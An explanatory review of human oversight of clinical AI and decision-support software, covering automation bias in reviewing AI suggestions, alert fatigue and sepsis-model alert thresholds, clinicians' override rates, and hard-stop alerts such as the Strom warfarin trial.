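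Reviewers do better when they have some indication of which recommendations may be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training, ChatGPT-5.1 gave six recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The method depends on the other models being right, and a green light on a wrong answer could make physicians more likely to accept it.

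The imaging experiments show how much experience matters. In one that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with AI marks and once without.

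| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | Same scans rated clear, false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

False marks on the brain scans did not sway the most experienced readers, though each of those percentages is based on only 30 readings. On the mammograms, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggested category was wrong. One possible reason for the difference is that readers can inspect the particular vessel a mark points to, while a mammogram category is a judgement about how suspicious the whole picture looks.

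Software can also mislead a reader by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. In cases where the software missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it.

These percentages don't apply directly to hospitals. Errors were far more common in the experiments than they are in most working systems. If reviewers grow more complacent when errors are rare, they could catch a smaller share of them in practice. They could also catch a larger share, because no real patient depended on the answers in the experiments, and clinicians may take more care when one does.

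### Is review only symbolic?

In a *Lancet* Viewpoint, summarised and excerpted in *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that clinician-in-the-loop review offers more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection. They give three reasons. AI can amplify existing inequities on a huge scale. Oversight rules assume a single neutral reviewer, who is unlikely to notice harms to people disadvantaged in several ways at once. Clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning an output. Abulibdeh and colleagues think that a rule assuming someone is always available to check may even add risk in many poorer countries, where each clinician has very many patients.

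The experiments only partly support the point about clinicians' constraints. Catching a quarter to a third of errors provides some protection, though weak, and reviewers have done much better elsewhere. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That task was probably easier because errors were common enough for reviewers to expect them and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence.

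Clinicians also reject much of what AI offers them. According to audit logs analysed in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 healthcare professionals in New York used only 19.4% of drafted replies. They were not approving every draft, but this is little evidence of how well they detect errors, because a physician who discards four drafts may still send a fifth that is wrong.

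The best evidence against the Lancet argument comes from breast screening. In the MASAI trial, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard double reading, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Detection was also higher with AI in routine screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that when Denmark introduced AI-assisted reading, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, readers found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and those using AI recalled slightly fewer women for further tests.

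These results are compatible with the poor detection in Dratsch's experiment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a radiologist is right in 80% of cases when working alone, 90% when the software's suggestion is correct and 40% when it is wrong. If 5% of suggestions are wrong, she is right in 87.5% of cases overall. If 30% are wrong, as in the experiment, she is right in only 75%. The software improves her overall accuracy as long as fewer than 20% of its suggestions are wrong. A radiologist can therefore miss most of the software's errors and still serve her patients better on average, although the patients whose scans the software gets wrong are worse off.

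To show that human review adds protection, a study has to compare clinicians using AI with AI alone. The MASAI trial had no AI-only group, so it can support using AI but can't show that reviewing its output helps. In studies that make this comparison, the reviewer often looks less useful. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A 2026 meta-analysis that Amoei and colleagues cite found that clinicians and language models together did not reliably outperform the better of the two.

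*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial with a more favourable result, in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks. Zöller and colleagues (2025), whom Amoei and colleagues also cite, compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases. Physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors did from one another, so a physician and a model are more likely to compensate for each other's mistakes than two models are. This helps only while their judgements stay separate. In an analysis of 58 cases from another trial, the model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, and in 3% when it answered first.

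Written cases also put the reviewer at a disadvantage because they give the model everything the physician knows. On a ward, she can examine the patient and may know things that aren't in the record, so Goh's trial is weak evidence that she would add nothing in practice. Sánchez suggests another explanation for the contrast with breast screening: a radiologist can check a mark by looking at one spot, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this directly, though it fits the finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

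Abulibdeh and colleagues have a stronger case about inequity. Sánchez describes an audit in which Obermeyer and colleagues used data on 49,618 people at an American hospital to examine a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it selected too few Black patients. In a simulation that used a direct measure of illness instead, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have seen the problem, so "symbolic" fairly describes case-by-case review here, as it did for the sepsis model's poor calibration, but the word is too strong for errors that a clinician can check against the image or chart.

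### Lost skill and borrowed framing

Some researchers also fear that clinicians who rely on AI will gradually lose the skill to catch its errors. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight suspicious growths during colonoscopy. They looked at 1,443 procedures, all done without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% in the three months after.

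The drop is worrying, but the study had no control group, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some of it. The study also doesn't show that the loss lasts or occurs in other specialties. If the effect is real, it matters for review because only the doctor can catch a growth that the software fails to highlight.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, suggest that when a clinician reads a fluent AI account of a case before forming her own view, she stops generating explanations and starts checking the one on the page. She might correct a dose and a date in the draft without considering a diagnosis it left out. They present this as a hypothesis and propose testing it by comparing clinicians who see the AI's account first with others who start without it. If they are right, the first group should think of fewer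 possible diagnoses and catch fewer planted errors. They also caution that the evidence for lost skill is mostly conceptual arguments, one-off observations and simulations.

AI scribes may weaken review by leaving doctors with a poorer memory of the consultation, which they rely on to check the draft. AHRQ points out that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it, so a doctor who uses a scribe may recall less about her patients than one who writes her own notes. AHRQ raises this only as a possibility, but researchers could test it cheaply by asking doctors with and without a scribe what their patients told them that morning.

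## Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in clinicians' response to alerts, including valid ones, after exposure to many unhelpful ones. Unlike an AI-drafted note, which a doctor chooses to open before signing, an alert usually interrupts her during other work, and she may see dozens in a day. Alert fatigue weakens oversight when clinicians dismiss warnings without reading them.

### From a score to an alert

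A risk model only produces a number. Before that number interrupts anyone, a hospital has to settle:

- the threshold, which is the score at which the software raises an alert;
- the repetition rule, which determines whether a patient who stays above the threshold sets off further alerts;
- the recipient, who may be a nurse, a doctor, a pharmacist or a whole team;
- the required response, which may be anything from an acknowledgement to a hard stop.

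Without a rule limiting repeat alerts, even a small ward would get many alerts. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, sells a sepsis model that scores each patient from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). A ward with 20 patients therefore generates 1,920 scores a day. If 4% of them pass the alert threshold, staff could get 77 alerts a day, many about the same few patients.

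The choice of who receives an alert can also multiply the work it creates. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis alert that let a nurse page residents, pharmacists and the charge nurse to the bedside. Every false alarm could therefore take up several people's time. In a surgical intensive care unit, the time to antibiotics fell from 4.2 hours to 1.6, but the study was small and had no concurrent control group.

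A sepsis alert at Penn State's medical center in Hershey shows how these choices can go wrong. It popped up whenever a clinician opened the chart of an adult patient who met fixed criteria for sepsis. The clinician could ignore it, open a page of suggested treatments, or pick a reason why the patient did not need treatment. Picking a reason silenced the alert for a while, but the screen did not show this. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports a 2022 survey of the hospital's junior doctors. Of the 80 who knew about the alert, 45% did not know how to suppress it, and a third said nurses also contacted them about the same alerts.

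### Too many alerts, or too many wrong ones

Alert fatigue has two main causes: the volume of alerts and experience with incorrect ones. A nurse with 77 alerts in a day does not have time to investigate them all, even if every one is correct. If nine alerts in ten turn out to be wrong, she learns to expect the next one to be wrong too, and may dismiss it unread even when she has few alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) suggests that this may reflect probability matching, a tendency to act on a signal about as often as doing so proves useful.

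A remedy for one cause of alert fatigue may not address the other. Deleting half the alerts at random would reduce the nurse's workload but leave the rest just as unreliable. A more accurate model might restore her trust but still produce more alerts than she can handle.

Of the 80 Penn State trainees who knew about the sepsis alert, 62.5% said it fired too often and caused alert fatigue. Of the 67 who found the alert or the treatment page unhelpful, about three-quarters said this was because the alert fired for patients who did not have sepsis, and 69% said it was because the alert fired for patients already receiving treatment. Only 92 of the 673 trainees responded to the survey, and those annoyed by the alert may have been more likely to respond.

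Fatigue also takes different forms. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some did not notice alerts at all. Others recognised an alert by its title or colour and closed it by habit, which one doctor compared to playing "whack-a-mole". Many who processed alerts this way did not feel fatigued. Others found it tiring to work out what an alert meant and how to respond.

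### Why most alerts for a rare condition are wrong

Even a fairly accurate model gives mostly false alarms when few patients have the condition. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. The model has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 16 of them. Its specificity is 90%, so it also flags 98 of the 980 patients without sepsis. Staff receive 114 alerts, of which 16, or 14%, are correct. This percentage is the model's positive predictive value.

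The same calculation works for any number of patients. Prevalence is the share who have the condition:

**Positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]**

If 100 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis instead of 20, the same model would raise 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, and its predictive value would be 47%. A hospital can therefore get far more reliable alerts from the same software in intensive care than on a general ward.

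Raising the threshold makes the model miss more cases but raise fewer false alarms. The table compares two thresholds for the original 20 cases.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| Correct alerts | 16 | 12 |
| False alerts | 98 | About 29 |
| All alerts | 114 | About 41 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 29% |
| Share of alerts staff act on (assumed) | 40% | 80% |
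| Cases treated after an alert | About 6 | About 10 |

The higher threshold detects fewer cases but leads to more treatment, because staff act on a larger share of its alerts. This result depends on assumed response rates. If staff acted on the same share of alerts at both thresholds, the lower one would lead to more treatment. If they act on 40% of alerts at the lower threshold, they must act on more than 53% at the higher one for it to lead to more treatment.

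The example also assumes that staff are equally likely to act on correct and false alerts. If they can quickly tell the two apart, the lower threshold looks better.

### The updated Epic model

Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems, after each had started using it. About 3.3% of the encounters involved sepsis. To compare the sites fairly, they set the threshold at each one to catch 60% of cases.

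They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) to measure how well the scores separated patients who developed sepsis from those who did not. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient from the first group a higher score than one from the second, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

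| Health system | Threshold score | AUC | Positive predictive value | Patients flagged per case | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | About 8 | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | About 4 | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 4 | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 5 | 21 |

The model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it best at MetroHealth, but its alerts were more often correct in Oregon. Sepsis was more common in Oregon, at 6.4% of the encounters analyzed, compared with 1.8% at MetroHealth. The alert thresholds also differed so much that a hospital copying another's setting could miss many cases or get far more alerts than it expected.

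The figures in the last column are higher than those beside it because they are based on individual alerts, and one patient can set off many. An alert also counts as correct only if sepsis begins within 12 hours. Staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each such case. If sepsis at any later point in the hospital stay counts, the figure falls to between four and eight.

Alerts were most frequent just after admission and declined over the stay. In a simulation, silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one cut the total substantially, but the alerts' predictive value stayed low.

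These results may slightly overstate the model's performance. The alerts were live, so they could have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. But sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. The analysis also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because those patients met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, which the model needs to score reliably that early. All four systems had tuned the model to their own patients, and the study did not test whether the model saved lives.

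The second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model did better than the first at every site. The first had a predictive value of only 7% to 14% for the same patients. Its best-known evaluation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), covered 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. That evaluation is now mainly of historical interest, although by Epic's count more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

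### How muting can hide a useful alert

Silencing alerts for eight hours may also suppress the one that staff most need. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examined 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system around Boston. The second version of Epic's model ran there without showing its scores to clinicians.

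The model had an AUC of 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score. This method favors the model because, for a patient with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off false alarms, since they typically stayed less than five hours, compared with almost a week for those with sepsis.

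Staff receive alerts one at a time, so the researchers also tested, for each hour, whether the patient's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62 and the predictive value to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one. When they modelled muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance.

Suppose a patient arrives in pain with a racing heart and sets off an alert at 9:00. A nurse finds no sign of sepsis, and the software mutes further alerts until 17:00. At 15:00 the patient starts to deteriorate and the score climbs, but no alert appears until the muting ends. Sepsis sets in at 18:00, so staff have one hour's warning instead of three.

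The timing of alerts and sepsis cases at Tufts made this kind of loss likely. In the first two hours of a stay, 13.6% of scores reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later on. Nearly three-quarters of sepsis cases began within the first 12 hours. An alert on arrival could therefore suppress further alerts for much of the period when sepsis was most likely to start. When the model did give advance warning, the median lead time was only two hours.

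Tuttle and colleagues suggest that this probably explains the drop, but they did not test it separately. The 0.53 figure is for the model combined with one muting rule, and a shorter muting period might reduce performance less. Tufts also used the model without tuning it to local patients. At the four systems Wong and colleagues studied, the AUC for individual scores was 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. A hospital that tunes the model can probably expect better than 0.62, but it should still test any muting rule on its own records before using it.

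### How often clinicians override alerts

The best-known override rates come from older rule-based alerts, such as those that warn a doctor who orders two drugs that interact. A 2006 review that Ancker and colleagues cite found rates of 49% to 96%. All the alerts in the table below use fixed rules or a simple points score, not machine learning.

| Alert | Place and period | Overridden or ignored |
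|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | Hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, 2020 | 92.2% |
| Drug interactions and allergies | New York primary care clinics, 2010–2013 | Over 99% |
| Reminders about recommended care | The same clinics | About 80% |
| Drug allergies | Two American academic centres, 2004 and 2013 | 83.3%, rising to 87.6% |
| Early warning score from vital signs | Two Duke hospitals, study published in 2019 | 86% |
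| Painkillers that may not suit a patient's genes | 2020–2024 | 37% |

Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) report the Medina result in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The New York figures come from Ancker and colleagues' own study. The review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* gives the allergy figures, and Amusa and colleagues describe the Duke study. The last row comes from *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*.

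Comparable figures for AI alerts are scarce. Amusa and colleagues report that nurses promptly acknowledged nearly all alerts from COMPOSER, a deep-learning sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego, and usually accepted them. Each nurse received only about 1.65 alerts a month, so the low volume may explain the nurses' response as much as the model's quality does.

### When an override is right

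A clinician can override an alert and still follow its advice. In 60% of overrides in Medina, doctors prescribed the drug but said they would take the recommended precaution. They gave the reason "will monitor as recommended" for 33% of overrides and "will adjust the dose as recommended" for 27%. However, the stated reasons are not fully reliable. One of the Australian doctors told Newton and colleagues that nobody had explained how to respond, so "you just choose something that makes sense".

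A doctor may also override an alert because she knows something that the alert rule doesn't account for. Doctors overrode 60% of the genetic alerts for painkillers when the patient had taken that class of drug before, but only about 4% when the patient had not. A patient's past tolerance of a drug is some reason to continue it, although it does not prove that every override was safe.

When alerts have a low predictive value, even a clinician with perfect judgement will override most of them. In the invented example with 114 alerts, that clinician would dismiss the 98 false ones and have an override rate of 86%. A clinician who dismissed 98 alerts at random would have the same rate but act on only about two of the 16 real cases. The override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of individual staff.

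### Whether each extra alert weakens the others

Ancker and colleagues measured how the number of alerts affects the response to each one. They analysed about 1.27 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians received between 2010 and mid-2013. For each extra reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

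Suppose a clinician who gets two reminders per visit accepts 30% of them. If the 30% decline with each additional reminder holds, she would accept 21% of three reminders or about 15% of four. In each case she would accept about 0.6 reminders per visit, so the third and fourth would take up her time without noticeably increasing the number she acts on.

The study compared clinicians with one another and did not change the number of alerts they saw. Clinicians with sicker patients may get more reminders and have better reasons to decline them, although the study adjusted for the number of conditions patients had. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference. The pattern was weaker for drug alerts, partly because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and could hardly accept fewer.

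Two other studies that Ancker and colleagues cite also found worse responses when people received more messages or alerts. In a randomised trial of public health messages, each extra message per week cut recipients' odds of remembering the content by 41%. In a study of drug interactions with the blood thinner warfarin, the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time. However, the 2006 review found no relationship between alert volume and override rates across studies, and neither did a later study of drug alerts. Comparisons between hospitals may hide an effect, because the hospitals' alerts also differ in quality.

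It is less clear whether clinicians get used to an alert over time. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found that responses peaked early and then declined for only one, for flu vaccination, where the season probably explained it. But six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, and another study found that doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The Australian doctors also described growing complacent, becoming careful again after a mistake, and then slipping back.

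A higher volume of alerts probably does make clinicians less responsive, and repeated alerts are especially unlikely to be worth their attention. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient. For drug alerts, the figure was 99.9%. These studies all concern rule-based alerts or plain messages, so the 30% estimate may not apply to AI alerts.

### Comparing the remedies

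Stricter criteria can sharply reduce the number of alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes an academic medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut alerts by 75% and made clinicians more willing to accept them. The account does not give the number of useful alerts lost.

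A single higher threshold may also work poorly for some patients. At Tufts, a threshold of 25 wrongly flagged about 32% of hospitalisations without sepsis among patients over 69, but less than 1% among those under 34. Raising the threshold for everyone would prevent many false alarms about older patients, but the model would miss even more sepsis cases among the younger group, where it already caught only 35% of them.

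Severity tiers keep the lower threshold but reserve interruptions for the highest scores. In the invented example, about 41 patients would trigger an interruption, including 12 with sepsis. About 73 others, including four with sepsis, would appear on a list that staff check when they have time. Tiering saves effort if staff can check the list quickly, but those four patients may wait longer for treatment.

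Little direct evidence exists on what tiering alerts by severity achieves. The closest result in Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of 75 studies, is that tailoring alerts about patients with kidney problems to the patient's situation reduced inappropriate overrides. That is different from ranking alerts by severity. Hospitals may also struggle to agree on the tiers. In the *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians wanted highly sensitive interruptions only for critical situations, while the people governing the system wanted them in all circumstances.

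Silent periods substantially reduced alert volume in a simulation by Wong and colleagues, but they also lowered AUC to 0.53 at Tufts. A more selective rule could avoid some of this harm. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* proposes one alert per episode, with a new alert if the patient's risk climbs well above the level that triggered the first. Under this rule, the rising score at 15:00 in the earlier timeline could trigger a second alert. The paper describes how to build the rule and states that it does not change the model's accuracy. It is not yet known whether the rule helps patients.

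Non-interruptive displays put the score on a dashboard or list for staff to consult. Among the Penn State trainees who found the tools unhelpful, 40% asked for such a display, making it the most popular suggestion. The risk is that staff won't look at it. The Australian doctors mostly failed to notice passive alerts, though they sometimes missed interruptive ones too. Duke reduced this risk with Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system, by assigning rapid response nurses to monitor its dashboard. Compliance with the three-hour sepsis treatment standard reportedly doubled after Duke introduced the system (Amusa et al.). The programme also included extensive training, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the display alone.

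A worklist helps only if staff can act on it. Duke also used Epic's readmission model, and showed high-risk patients on worklists for discussion with case managers. Staff could intervene for only about a quarter of the discharges the model flagged.

With an alert budget, the hospital first decides how many alerts staff can investigate properly, then sets the threshold to stay within that number. Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026) propose this for intensive care in *From Sentiment to Signal*. On a 20-patient ward with 1,920 scores a day, a budget of four alerts a day would let only about 0.2% of scores trigger an alert. Suppressing repeat alerts would let the hospital set a lower threshold within the same budget.

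Nobody has established what the alert budget should be. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users*, a 2020 survey paper, found limited evidence on how many irrelevant alerts prescribers can tolerate. Martin-Loeches and Cai's proposal is also untested, so the nearest evidence comes from systems that produced very different numbers of alerts. Duke's early warning score raised 175,357 alerts in a year, with some patients setting off more than 100 in a day, and had no measurable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. After San Diego introduced COMPOSER, which produced 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 17%. The two systems differed in many ways besides alert volume, and the COMPOSER study compared periods before and after the launch, so other improvements in care could explain part of the fall.

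Hospitals can also turn off alerts that are no longer useful. Ancker and colleagues report that after a children's hospital removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell modestly, from 93% to 86%. At Penn State, 88% of the trainees who found the sepsis tools unhelpful supported switching the alert off temporarily.

Some alerts need repair. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* notes that an alert can start misfiring after a change in clinical advice, workflow or software. A change in patients can have a similar effect. In one study that Amusa and colleagues review, sepsis alerts rose by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the model was temporarily out of use.

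*A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a tool's governance include criteria for withdrawing it. Those criteria should include patient outcomes as well as how often staff override the alert. An alert that clinicians dismiss 95 times in 100 may still be worth keeping if the other five prevent serious harm.

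## Hard stops and forced steps

When clinicians dismiss most warnings, a hospital may turn some of them into hard stops, which a clinician cannot dismiss on her own. A forced step is a milder option. The clinician can complete it alone but cannot skip it, as when she must retype the patient's initials before placing an order. Both can change behaviour more than an ordinary alert, but a hard stop can also keep a patient from getting treatment in time. Most of the evidence comes from software that applies fixed rules, not from AI.

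### From trigger to release

Suppose a doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient who already takes a drug that interacts with it. The software blocks the order and displays the reason. The doctor phones the pharmacy to explain why the patient needs the antibiotic, and a pharmacist releases the order ten minutes after it was placed. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes this kind of release, through a call to a pharmacist or a medical specialist.

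If another patient's emergency interrupts her before she phones, the order stays blocked. The nurse can't see the order and so has no reason to ask about it, and the doctor may not notice until her round at 8:00 the next morning. If this happens to 5% of blocked orders and the other 95% are delayed by ten minutes, the average delay is about 52 minutes, of which 42 come from the forgotten orders. A hospital that measured only how fast its pharmacists answer the phone would miss most of the delay.

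| Control | What it holds up | Who can release it | What happens to the patient meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft stop | A new order | The clinician, by dismissing the message | Waits a few seconds |
| Forced step | A new order | The clinician, by completing the step | Waits a few seconds |
| Hard stop | A new order | A third party, or nobody | Goes without the treatment until someone releases it |
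| Expiring order | Treatment already under way | Any prescriber who renews it | Gets the treatment until the order lapses, then nothing |

Definitions of these terms vary. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* counts any alert that a prescriber must respond to as a hard stop, which would include many forced steps. It also shows how a legal limit can be built into software. After the state limited opioid prescriptions, one administrator said his organisation had set up its record system so that prescribers "cannot prescribe for more than that".

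An expiring order stops a drug without interrupting anyone, which is also its danger. Galimam, Panozzo and colleagues (2022), in *“Antibiotic hardstop” on electronic prescribing*, studied two Australian hospitals where antibiotic orders end after five days unless the prescriber changes the setting or renews the order. They compared 100 patients with lung infections treated before the change with 100 treated after it. The average course was about two days shorter after the change. The hospitals introduced electronic prescribing at the same time, so the expiry rule may not explain the whole reduction.

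Orders expired for 34 of the 100 later patients. Doctors deliberately stopped the antibiotic for 12, switched 10 from a drip to tablets, and continued it for another 10. The remaining two missed treatment by accident, one for 24 hours and one for 48, but neither had a documented injury. Low weekend staffing and a computer outage contributed to these lapses. Galimam and colleagues suggest that the software should prompt the team before an order expires. They also worry that doctors will get used to renewing expired orders without thinking.

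### The Strom trial

The best-known test of a hard stop ended early because it delayed treatment. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran it in two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006 to February 2007 and published the results in 2010. They wanted to stop doctors from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that increases warfarin's bleeding risk. According to Penn Medicine, Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter.

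The software blocked an order for either drug if the patient was already on the other, and it blocked both if a clinician ordered them together. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get past the block by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist. The researchers called the block a "nearly" hard stop because some orders could still go through.

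Researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, almost all of them resident physicians, to the new hard-stop alert or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination. Clinicians responded as desired, by not reordering the drug within ten minutes, after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. The ten-minute limit may exaggerate the difference, because a pharmacist's call could change a doctor's mind after that.

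The hospital's ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the alert so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the control group might be unethical. It allowed the trial only if someone monitored patients for harm. That monitoring identified four patients in the hard-stop group whose treatment was late, two needing the antibiotic and two needing warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four came to harm, Penn Medicine reports, but the board ended the trial. The hospitals abandoned the alert and went back to pharmacists' calls.

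The alert prevented inappropriate orders but also delayed needed treatment, because the patient did not get the drug if the doctor did nothing after seeing the alert. Strom thought the delays probably occurred because prescribers got distracted before phoning the pharmacist. A doctor who forgot to call would not have reordered the drug within ten minutes, so the trial's main measure would have counted her case as a success.

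Strom suggested that a simpler process might reduce the delays. It might also reduce the benefit, because if orders were easier to release, some doctors would go ahead with orders they should have given up.

If the trial's hard-stop group had responded at the control group's rate, clinicians would have given up about 26 orders instead of 111. By this rough estimate, the alert prevented about 85 more orders, or about 21 for each delay the monitors found. It does more good than harm only if the average delay does less than 21 times as much harm as the average prevented order would have done. Most patients who take both drugs will not bleed seriously, so the harm avoided per prevented order may be small. In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston judged that missing the antibiotic put patients at greater risk than the drug combination did,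 because the antibiotic is the best treatment for some serious infections.

### Results across studies

Most hard stops that researchers have studied did better than Strom's. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 studies. Health outcomes improved in 79% of the studies that measured them, and process outcomes, such as whether doctors ordered a recommended test, improved in 88%. The improvements included fewer blood clots in trauma patients and fewer unnecessary MRI scans for back pain.

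These percentages are shares of studies and do not measure how much patients benefited. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* swaps the two percentages between the outcomes. Its more detailed breakdown is less encouraging, with measures of how hospitals delivered care improving in 11 of 15 studies but patients' health improving in only half of the studies that examined it. The review also counts some required fields as hard stops, even though a clinician can fill them in without anyone else's approval.

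Only 11 of the 32 studies reported on unintended consequences. The delays in the Strom trial were discovered because someone was looking for them, so the lack of such reports from the other 21 studies is weak evidence of safety.

Hard stops worked better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them. In the fourth, which tested reminders for staff to renew orders for restraining patients, the two worked about equally well. One of the four studies found that a hard stop saved more money than a soft stop by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. None compared how many patients each type of alert harmed, which is what a hospital most needs to know before replacing a soft stop with a hard one.

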